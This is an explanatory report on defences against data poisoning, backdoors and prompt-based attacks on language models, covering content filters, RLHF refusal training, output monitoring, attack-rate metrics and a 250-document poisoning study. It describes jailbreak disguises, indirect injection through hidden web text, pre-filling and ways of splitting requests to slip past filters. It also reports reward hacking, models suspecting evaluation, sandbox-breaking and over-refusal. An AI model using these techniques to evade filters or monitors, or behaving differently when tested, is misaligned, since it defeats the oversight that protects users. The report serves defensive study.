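# Output monitoring, RLHF and content filters as defences against data poisoning and prompt-based attacks

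## The attacks, the three defences and how success is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous body of text, mostly gathered in bulk from the public web, from which it learns general patterns. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on smaller, more carefully chosen data, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Companies use the finished model in chatbots, search tools and agents (programs in which a model's output triggers actions, such as opening a web page or sending an email).

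Nobody reads most of the text used to pre-train a large language model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. To collect that much, a developer has to accept text from strangers. The finished model also takes in text from strangers, through users' prompts and the pages it fetches for them. An attacker can therefore target the model during training or in use.

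### Attacks during training and in use

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data so that it learns behaviour its developer does not want. Suppose someone fills hundreds of web pages with the claim that penguins are native to Scotland. If a developer's crawler collects those pages for training, the model may repeat the claim.

It can be easy to get text into a training set because many of the sources are open. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, point to Wikipedia pages, which outsiders can edit, and to platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and datasets. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that a domain on such a list can change hands, and the new owner then controls what developers download from it. A dataset's publisher can guard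 against this by supplying a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, so that developers can reject any file that no longer matches. This check doesn't catch files that were already poisoned when the publisher compiled the list. Fine-tuning data is also exposed because developers often collect it from many human contributors.

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a model might write ordinary prose unless a prompt contains the words "marmalade telescope", in which case it answers in rhyme. Unlike the penguin claim, which anyone who asked about penguins would see, the rhyming would not appear in any test that left out those two words, and a developer has no reason to include them. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data, or can publish a ready-made model that already contains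 one.

Prompt-based attacks work through the text that a model reads when in use. They exploit the fact that a language model receives the application's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a fetched web page as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text typed into a form as if it were a command.

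A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, suppose a developer has trained a reading assistant never to reveal the endings of detective novels. A user asks it to play a retired butler reminiscing about the case, and in that role, it names the murderer. A strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain is a universal jailbreak, which is far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

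In direct prompt injection, the user's text overrides the application developer's instructions. These instructions are usually in a system prompt, which the application places before the user's text. For example, a bookshop's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only books in stock, but a customer gets it to write a poem by claiming that the rule no longer applies. This is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the model's developer didn't train it to refuse such requests. Many real attacks are both injections and jailbreaks.

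Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. For example, a recipe page could contain white text on a white background that tells any model summarising the page to compliment the author's cat. If the attack works, a user who asks for a summary of the recipe also gets the compliment. The attacker is a third party who controls a web page, document or email and never interacts with the application directly. The user is often the one harmed.

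### One request through a deployed system

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from models. This definition fits jailbreaks well but fits poisoning and indirect injection less well, because the user may be innocent in those attacks. Developers still use much the same defences against all three: safety training, filters and monitoring.

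A user might ask a chat service, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" This is a sensible household question, but someone who wanted to make a toxic gas might use similar wording.

The prompt first reaches an input filter. This is a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories, and it scores the prompt for each kind of harm the service wants to block. If a score exceeds a set threshold, the service returns a fixed refusal and the language model never runs. The filter can use only the prompt, since no answer exists yet. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, lists common disguises such as switching languages, wrapping the request in a play script, and replacing revealing words with innocuous ones. Each can make the classifier rate a prompt as harmless while the language model still interprets the request correctly. A filter that checks each prompt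 separately also never processes the whole of a request that a user spreads over ten turns of conversation.

Our question passes the input filter and reaches the safety-trained model. Safety training covers all later training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's rankings of answers to steer the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they devise attacks and train the model to refuse them. The model receives much more context than the input filter did, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents the application has fetched. It has no record of what the same account asked in other conversations unless the application supplies one, and no reliable marker of who wrote which passage. Its refusals are also only a learned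 tendency, with no built-in mechanism that blocks every harmful request.

The model writes a short list of combinations to avoid. An output filter, also a classifier outside the model, checks this answer before the user sees it or as it appears on the screen. It can catch harmful content even when the prompt disguised the request, unless the answer is disguised too. In the simplest arrangement, the filter sees only the answer, so it can miss answers that are harmful only in light of the question. An exchange classifier addresses this by judging the prompt and answer together. A developer can also attach a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) instead of its text.

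Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this part of the system as a formula. With P for the prompt and LLM for the safety-trained model, the user receives

$$\mathsf{Filter}\big(\mathsf{LLM}(\mathsf{Filter}(P))\big)$$

The input filter passes a prompt on unchanged if it classifies it as safe, and otherwise blocks it or returns a stock reply. The output filter does the same with the answer. In this setup, a jailbreak succeeds only if the input filter does not flag the prompt, the output filter does not flag the answer, and the final text meets the attacker's harmful goal. The third condition is needed because an attacker can disguise a request so heavily that it passes both filters but gets a useless reply.

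The formula doesn't account for what happens after the model answers. The service may keep a log of exchanges, which automated monitors or human reviewers can check later. They can compare many exchanges and link those from the same account. Forty questions in one night that approach the same gas from different angles may be suspicious, even if a single question about cleaning products isn't. However, a later review can't take back an answer that the user has already copied.

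Sources differ on where filtering ends and monitoring begins. BlueDot uses "input/output monitoring" for the filters themselves. Vassilev and colleagues treat detecting and ending harmful exchanges as one measure and monitoring user activity as another, which is the more useful division. A filter checks one text and either blocks it or lets it through. Output monitoring is broader and means checking what a model produces, live or afterwards, in order to stop it, send it for review or act against an account. A live monitor may therefore act as a filter, but monitoring may also let the answer through, record it, refer it to a person, and lead days later to a ban or a fix for the weakness the attacker found. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, adds failsafes and human overrides to the possible responses.

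Content filters are poorly suited to stopping backdoors. A trigger such as "marmalade telescope" contains nothing that an input filter would recognise as harmful. An output filter can help only if the planted behaviour falls into one of its categories. Answers in rhyme do not, and code with a subtle security hole may not either. Developers can try to clean the training data beforehand, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that poisoned text may be very hard to find in a large corpus. They also mention two newer proposals, searching a model's internals for the features that make up a backdoor and detecting triggers as they arrive.

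Stacking imperfect safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors are increasingly common in research and deployment. How much stacking helps depends on whether the layers fail on different prompts. They may well fail on the same ones, particularly if the filter is a language model trained on similar data.

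### What the rates measure

The commonest figure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the unwanted behaviour. For jailbreaks, researchers take a list of harmful goals, attack the model once or more for each, and have a judge, normally another model, decide whether the answer fulfils the goal:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful goals that the answers fulfil}}{\text{all harmful goals tried}}$$

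In *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the judge the original harmful request to compare with the answer. They withhold the disguised prompt because a disguise can change the wording so much that it hides the intent. It also matters which defences the attack faced. Xin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for attacking the model without the filters that surround it in a real product.

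For a filter, the corresponding figure is the detection rate: the share of harmful prompts, or of answers to them, that it flags. Harmful items that neither the input nor the output filter flags make up the pass rate. (In their formula for it, Xin and colleagues write FP for a harmful text that a filter misses, which most of the literature would call a false negative.)

An invented example shows how these figures relate. Suppose attackers send 100 disguised harmful requests, and the model without filters would give harmful answers to 40 of them. The input filter flags 70 of the prompts, and the output filter, when testers run it on all 100 answers, flags 50. If the two filters erred independently, 15 per cent of the requests (0.3 × 0.5) would get past both. Suppose instead that 20 get past both, because the filters miss some of the same attacks, and that 12 of those 20 produce harmful answers.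 The model alone has an attack success rate of 40 per cent, the filters have a pass rate of 20 per cent, and the whole system has an attack success rate of 12 per cent. Any of the three could appear in an abstract as the rate at which attacks "succeed".

None of these measures means much without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs or outputs that a filter wrongly flags. A filter that blocks everything detects every attack but is useless. Developers therefore choose a threshold, and lowering it catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as questions about bleach. Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate would turn away 10,000 requests a day at a service that receives a million harmless ones. The choice of harmless test prompts also matters. Any filter can allow a request for a pancake recipe, so Xin and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a harmless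 one on the same topic. Each added classifier also requires more computing, since it has to run on ordinary traffic as well as on attacks. One defence may block more attacks while another disturbs fewer users, in which case neither is better in every respect. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together and plotting defences against one another.

The other missing quantity is effort. If an attack works on one try in twenty and the tries are independent, ten tries will succeed at least once about 40 per cent of the time, and a hundred almost always will. Bengio and colleagues therefore report prompt injection as success within ten attempts, which is always at least as high as success per attempt. A measure of effort should also include skill, money and patience. Vassilev and colleagues caution that present evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time,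 resources or luck could do, and that any evaluation describes a single moment. Xu and colleagues object to relying on the attack success rate alone because two attacks with the same rate may differ in how reliably they work from one run to the next and in whether they carry over to other models.

The difficulty of a test depends most on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. Replaying old jailbreaks against a new filter measures only whether the filter recognises those jailbreaks. A real attacker needs only an ordinary account to read a refusal, change the prompt and try again. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They observe that new defences too often look very powerful until someone tries an attack that the inventors had not foreseen. Running the same attacks on a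 helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse, gives a baseline without safeguards. The comparison gives some idea of how much of a low success rate is due to the defence and how much to the model's inability to answer.

### Who controls each layer

All of this assumes that someone can run the layers. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send in text and get text back. Every request passes through this host, which can filter it, log it and close the account that sent it. Only the developer decides on the pre-training data and the safety training. A business that builds an application on someone else's hosted model writes the system prompt and may add its own filters, but it cannot read the model's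 activations. The user controls the prompt, and whoever wrote the pages that the model fetches controls their content.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where it has filters and monitoring only if they install them. A company that offers the same model as a service can add both, but they protect only that company's users. The downloaded weights retain the effects of safety training, along with any backdoor. But whoever downloads the model can train it further to remove its refusals, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. Hosted models can also be vulnerable to this because some hosts sell customers the ability to fine-tune, although those hosts can at least inspect the data customers submit.

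This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes fundamental limits on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor open-weight models. Researchers are looking for safeguards that would persist in the weights. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that later training has less to recover. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of open-weight models document few technical safeguards and rarely report whether their models resist tampering. The filters and monitors in the cases below therefore protect a model only while a host keeps running them.

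| Attack | Defence | Case below |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Safety training with RLHF | Training a model to refuse with human feedback |
| Data poisoning in pre-training | None at first; the case measures the attack | The 250-document experiment |
| A backdoor already in the model | Safety training | Whether safety training removes a planted backdoor |
| Data poisoning aimed at the defences | The defences are the target | Poisoning the data that trains the defences |
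| Known jailbreak methods | Input and output filters | Six content filters tested against ten known jailbreak methods |
| Universal jailbreaks | Input and output filters | Constitutional Classifiers |
| Jailbreaks that split question from answer | Exchange classifier | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
| Misuse of a live service | Monitoring, review and bans | Monitoring in deployment |
| Indirect prompt injection | Several layers together | Hidden instructions in web pages |

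## Training a model to refuse with human feedback

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives. It may well answer a harmful question, since answers tend to follow questions on the web. Developers want it to refuse, but nobody can write a complete rule for when it should. People can much more easily read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a training signal.

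Two projects in 2022 set the pattern for chat assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used RLHF to train an assistant that would also refuse harmful requests.

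Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT and asked their labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation, so the project was not really about refusal. For a while they also had labellers mark answers as "potentially harmful", but they stopped because it required too much guessing about how the text would be used. For example, an insulting paragraph is harmful in a customer chatbot but useful to someone building a detector for insults.

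### From pairs of answers to a score

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons and takes less work than comparing each pair separately.

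Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In one task, the workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they red-teamed the model, attacking it to find its weaknesses. They tried to draw out harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and were told to choose the *more harmful* of the two. The researchers wanted to explore how badly the model could behave, but they later regretted this instruction.

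The next step is to train a reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this step to the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a statistical model of paired comparisons. This is still the textbook method, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), for example, gives the same loss.

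Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked diary. One answer declines and suggests talking to the neighbour, and the other explains how to pick the lock. People prefer the first. If the reward model scores the first answer 1.5 and the second −0.5, the gap of 2 implies a preference probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88 per cent, and the loss is $-\log 0.88$, about 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 2.13. Training also adjusts the gap much more strongly when the scores are swapped, because the strength of the adjustment is one minus the probability assigned to the human choice, which is 0.88 with the swapped scores and 0.12 with the original ones.

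The loss depends only on the gap between answers' scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

A reward model roughly approximates the preferences of a small group of people. Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with about 70 per cent accuracy. Agreement was lower at Anthropic, where researchers and their crowdworkers picked the same reply in about 63 per cent of cases.

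### Training against the score

The language model now writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models have drifted apart. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old models give to an answer, and averages this over the new model's answers.

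In the diary example, suppose the starting model would give the polite refusal one time in 100, and the trained model gives it 90 times in 100. The ratio is 90, and its natural logarithm is 4.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for the refusal is 0.45 points, much less than the 2 points it gains over the lock-picking answer, so the shift towards refusing is still worthwhile. Such a large shift would not be worthwhile for an answer with only a trivially higher score.

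The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) lists keeping new answers close to that data as one of the penalty's two purposes. Developers differ on how large a penalty they need. Bai and colleagues gave theirs a weight of 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

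In one test by Bai and colleagues, however, the reward models strongly favoured a fluent but subtly false account of US presidential elections over an honest admission of ignorance. Reinforcement learning tends to find such mistakes because it rewards high-scoring answers whether or not they deserve their scores. To measure the problem, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and checked its answers with the second. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting the first one's quirks. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

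### What refusal training blocks

The early gains on harm were modest for InstructGPT and larger for Anthropic's assistant. In 85 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's, but it produced only about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs, even when prompted to be respectful. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could push a model trained only for helpfulness into harmful replies far more easily than one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

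Today's models handle most requests that state their harmful aim openly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, says the company's older standard tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI now tests models on conversations based on real traffic that its existing models handled badly. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of these safety tests. OpenAI ran them without any filters around the model, so the results reflect the effect of training. The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the tests consist of hard cases.

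Newer models do not always refuse more reliably. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model gave a slightly lower share of harmless replies to single requests than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also tested it as an agent without production safeguards. It helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks (those that could serve attackers or defenders) more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious ones less often.

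Adversarial requests are a different matter. OpenAI used attacker models, language models whose job is to find jailbreaks, to write a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. It then measured how often each model refused, again without filters:

| Jailbreak category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
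| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released a few weeks after Astra. The jump from 5.8 to 97.3 per cent comes from an uneven comparison. The attackers were told to defeat earlier GPT models, so the set consists largely of prompts likely to work on those models. GPT-5.6 Sol certainly does not comply with 94 per cent of harmful biology requests in normal use. Astra has an advantage because nobody wrote these prompts to defeat it.

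There is still good reason to think the improvement is real. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra could not have scored above 90 per cent in every category just by learning to resist the attackers it had trained against. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which attackers changed their approach during a conversation in response to the model's replies. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although the attackers were quite unlike those used in training.

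A refusal rate above 90 per cent may not be enough against someone who keeps trying. Astra failed on 8.5 per cent of the cyberattack prompts, and at that rate ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is one reason developers don't rely on training alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test of jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons information, in which the model refused only 14 per cent of the attempts by itself and over 95 per cent with filters.

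All these rates come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

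### Why refusals fail on unfamiliar prompts

RLHF trains a model to be both helpful and harmless, and these goals often conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to a request for a bank robbery plan would be harmful. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data solved much of the problem, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. The resulting language model still has to balance the two goals on every prompt, and an attacker can try to shift that balance towards helpfulness.

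Xu and colleagues attribute the success of jailbreaks built on human persuasion and role-play to language models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. In the example of the retired butler who gives away the murderer, the request for the ending has not changed, but the prompt now also includes a character to play and a scene to complete, so refusing means failing at those too. A developer could weaken the tendency to follow instructions, but it is most of what customers pay for.

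The training data also covers very few of the ways someone can phrase a request. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons across all stages of their project. Their last batch, gathered from the most advanced models, contained no red-teaming data. Even a much larger dataset would include only a tiny fraction of the ways to disguise a request, put it in another language or approach it indirectly over a conversation.

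Whether the gaps matter depends on how well refusal generalises to prompts unlike those in training. The ability to follow instructions can generalise widely. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96 per cent of its training data was in English. If refusal generalises less well, there will be harmful prompts that the model can understand and answer but does not treat as harmful. Xu and colleagues list a class of attacks that exploit such weaknesses, including poor handling of some languages. A planted backdoor can be an extreme case, because the refusal training may never include its trigger.

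Refusal might be shallow because of how Bai and colleagues collected their data. They point out that to score well on a red-teaming prompt, a model probably only needs to recognise that the request is harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that." This is a much simpler skill than being helpful. A model that has learned what harmful requests usually look like, but little about why they are harmful, will miss one that looks different. Having crowdworkers pick the worse reply made this more likely, because the data contained plenty of examples of what to avoid and hardly any of a thoughtful response to someone with bad intentions.

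Refusal may also depend too much on the first few words of an answer. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so an answer that begins "I'm sorry, but" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that begins "Certainly, the first step is" will probably continue with the instructions. If nearly all the refusals in the training data start with an apology, the model gets little practice at stopping halfway through a harmful answer. An attacker who can control the opening words of the answer might then avoid the refusal.

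Some attackers can write the beginning of the model's answer themselves and let the model continue, which is called pre-filling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because they control all the text that goes into it. A hosted service can forbid it. Xu and colleagues left pre-filling out of their comparison of jailbreaks because they wanted to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour, so their results don't show how much refusals depend on how the answer begins. A natural remedy would be to train the model on answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then stop.

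The attacker also needs to find only one gap in the model's refusals, so the developer has to close them all. The developer must then repeat the fine-tuning for every new model. Xu and colleagues nonetheless find that fine-tuning is among the most common defences, largely because it adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer after training.

### Written policies, trained attackers and partial answers

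Bai and colleagues' first remedy was to retrain their models on fresher data. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks, using comparisons from the latest version, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the results. The new comparisons covered only helpfulness, so the experiment gives little information about refusals.

A more lasting change was to rely less on human judgements of harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from Anthropic, kept human feedback for helpfulness but took the feedback on harmlessness from an AI model working from written principles. A developer can then revise the principles without hiring people to label everything again. The principles still affect the finished model only through its training examples.

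Reasoning models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they reply. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to use this text to apply the company's rules to the request. It also gives them a large and varied set of worked examples based on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The hope is that a model that works through why a request is harmful will recognise it in an unfamiliar disguise, while a model that has only learned what harmful requests look like would not.

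OpenAI combines this with large-scale adversarial training, using jailbreaks from its attacker models, including GPT-Red. This addresses the coverage problem, since a machine can produce far more disguises than a few dozen crowdworkers. OpenAI credits Astra's high refusal rates to its robustness training. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning about a policy. The best-supported conclusion is that Astra as a whole resists this type of attack much better than its predecessor.

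Training Astra to refuse has not stopped every jailbreak. OpenAI's automated searches found new ones that got the model to help develop software exploits even with its other safeguards in place, and the company then added mitigations. The searchers had an unusual advantage because they could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

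The other main remedy changes what counts as a good response. Refusal training divides requests into acceptable and unacceptable, although many fall in between. OpenAI now scores "safe completions", where a response passes if nothing in it breaks the company's policies, whether or not it refuses. If a user asks about dangerous combinations of cleaning products, the model can name the ones to keep apart and explain what to do after an accident, but leave out anything that would help someone produce a gas on purpose. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had wanted something similar, a "hostage negotiator" model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

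This should also make it less useful to disguise a harmful request, because the model no longer has to guess the user's intentions correctly. It can give the same safe answer to a worried parent and a would-be poisoner. OpenAI reports that Astra was safer on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models. This result is more convincing than a higher refusal rate alone.

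### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal appeared as soon as developers trained models for harmlessness. Many of Bai and colleagues' early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. This happened because training had pushed the models' harmlessness scores to the very top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. The researchers partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts.

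Current models refuse harmless requests much less often. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely did so in its standard tests. OpenAI, however, cautions that GPT-6 Luna's resistance to jailbreaks may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. The 73 to 89 per cent in the table above may therefore make the model look better than it is.

One way to limit the drawbacks of refusal is to refuse more only where the risk is higher. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company considers high-risk, in which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. Other users keep the ordinary boundary. This approach depends on identifying the right accounts, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted.

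The clearest figures come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It tested Astra with its safeguards switched on, so the figures reflect filters as well as training. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. Given 1,000 similar harmless requests, GPT-5.6 Sol would have refused about 10 and Astra about 47.

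## The 250-document experiment: how little poisoned text is needed

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor before refusal training starts has to get poisoned text into the pre-training corpus. How practical this is depends partly on how much text it takes.

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by controlling 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data. Even that can be a lot of text, because developers train larger models on more data. A model with 13 billion parameters might need 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 per cent of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this because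 they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tried.

### Training 72 models

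The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal, makes roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

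The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. An attacker could use it to make a model useless on any web page that contained the trigger. The researchers chose this backdoor mainly because they could measure it during pre-training. They couldn't have measured a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers at that stage, because a model that has never learned to refuse may give those answers anyway.

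They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is a measure of how unpredictable a text is. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had picked each token from 20 equally likely ones. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had visibly degraded.

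With 250 documents, the rise was well above 50 at every size. The last column below gives approximate end-of-training values from the charts published with Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
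| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not get weaker. If anything, the smallest model was the most resistant. All four sizes showed similar rises with 500 documents, but the attack failed on all of them with 100.

### Why the number of documents mattered

Anthropic also plotted the results against the number of poisoned documents each model had trained on so far. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models behaved normally until they had trained on about 100 to 125, and then their perplexity after the trigger climbed steeply. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents probably failed because training ended just before the backdoor would have formed. The exact minimum is unknown because the researchers tested no number between 100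 and 250.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from extra clean text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or twice as much. A simpler reason may be that clean text almost never contains the trigger. A million more pages about gardening don't teach a model what normally follows "marmalade telescope", so they do little to counteract the few pages that contain it.

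The researchers then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

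The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch of training data contained many of them. This may be because a model updates its weights once per batch and has to make several updates in a row to learn the behaviour. In one test with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the backdoor took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples. The number was the same at three different points in training, which supports the main finding, but its size shows that 250 is not always enough.

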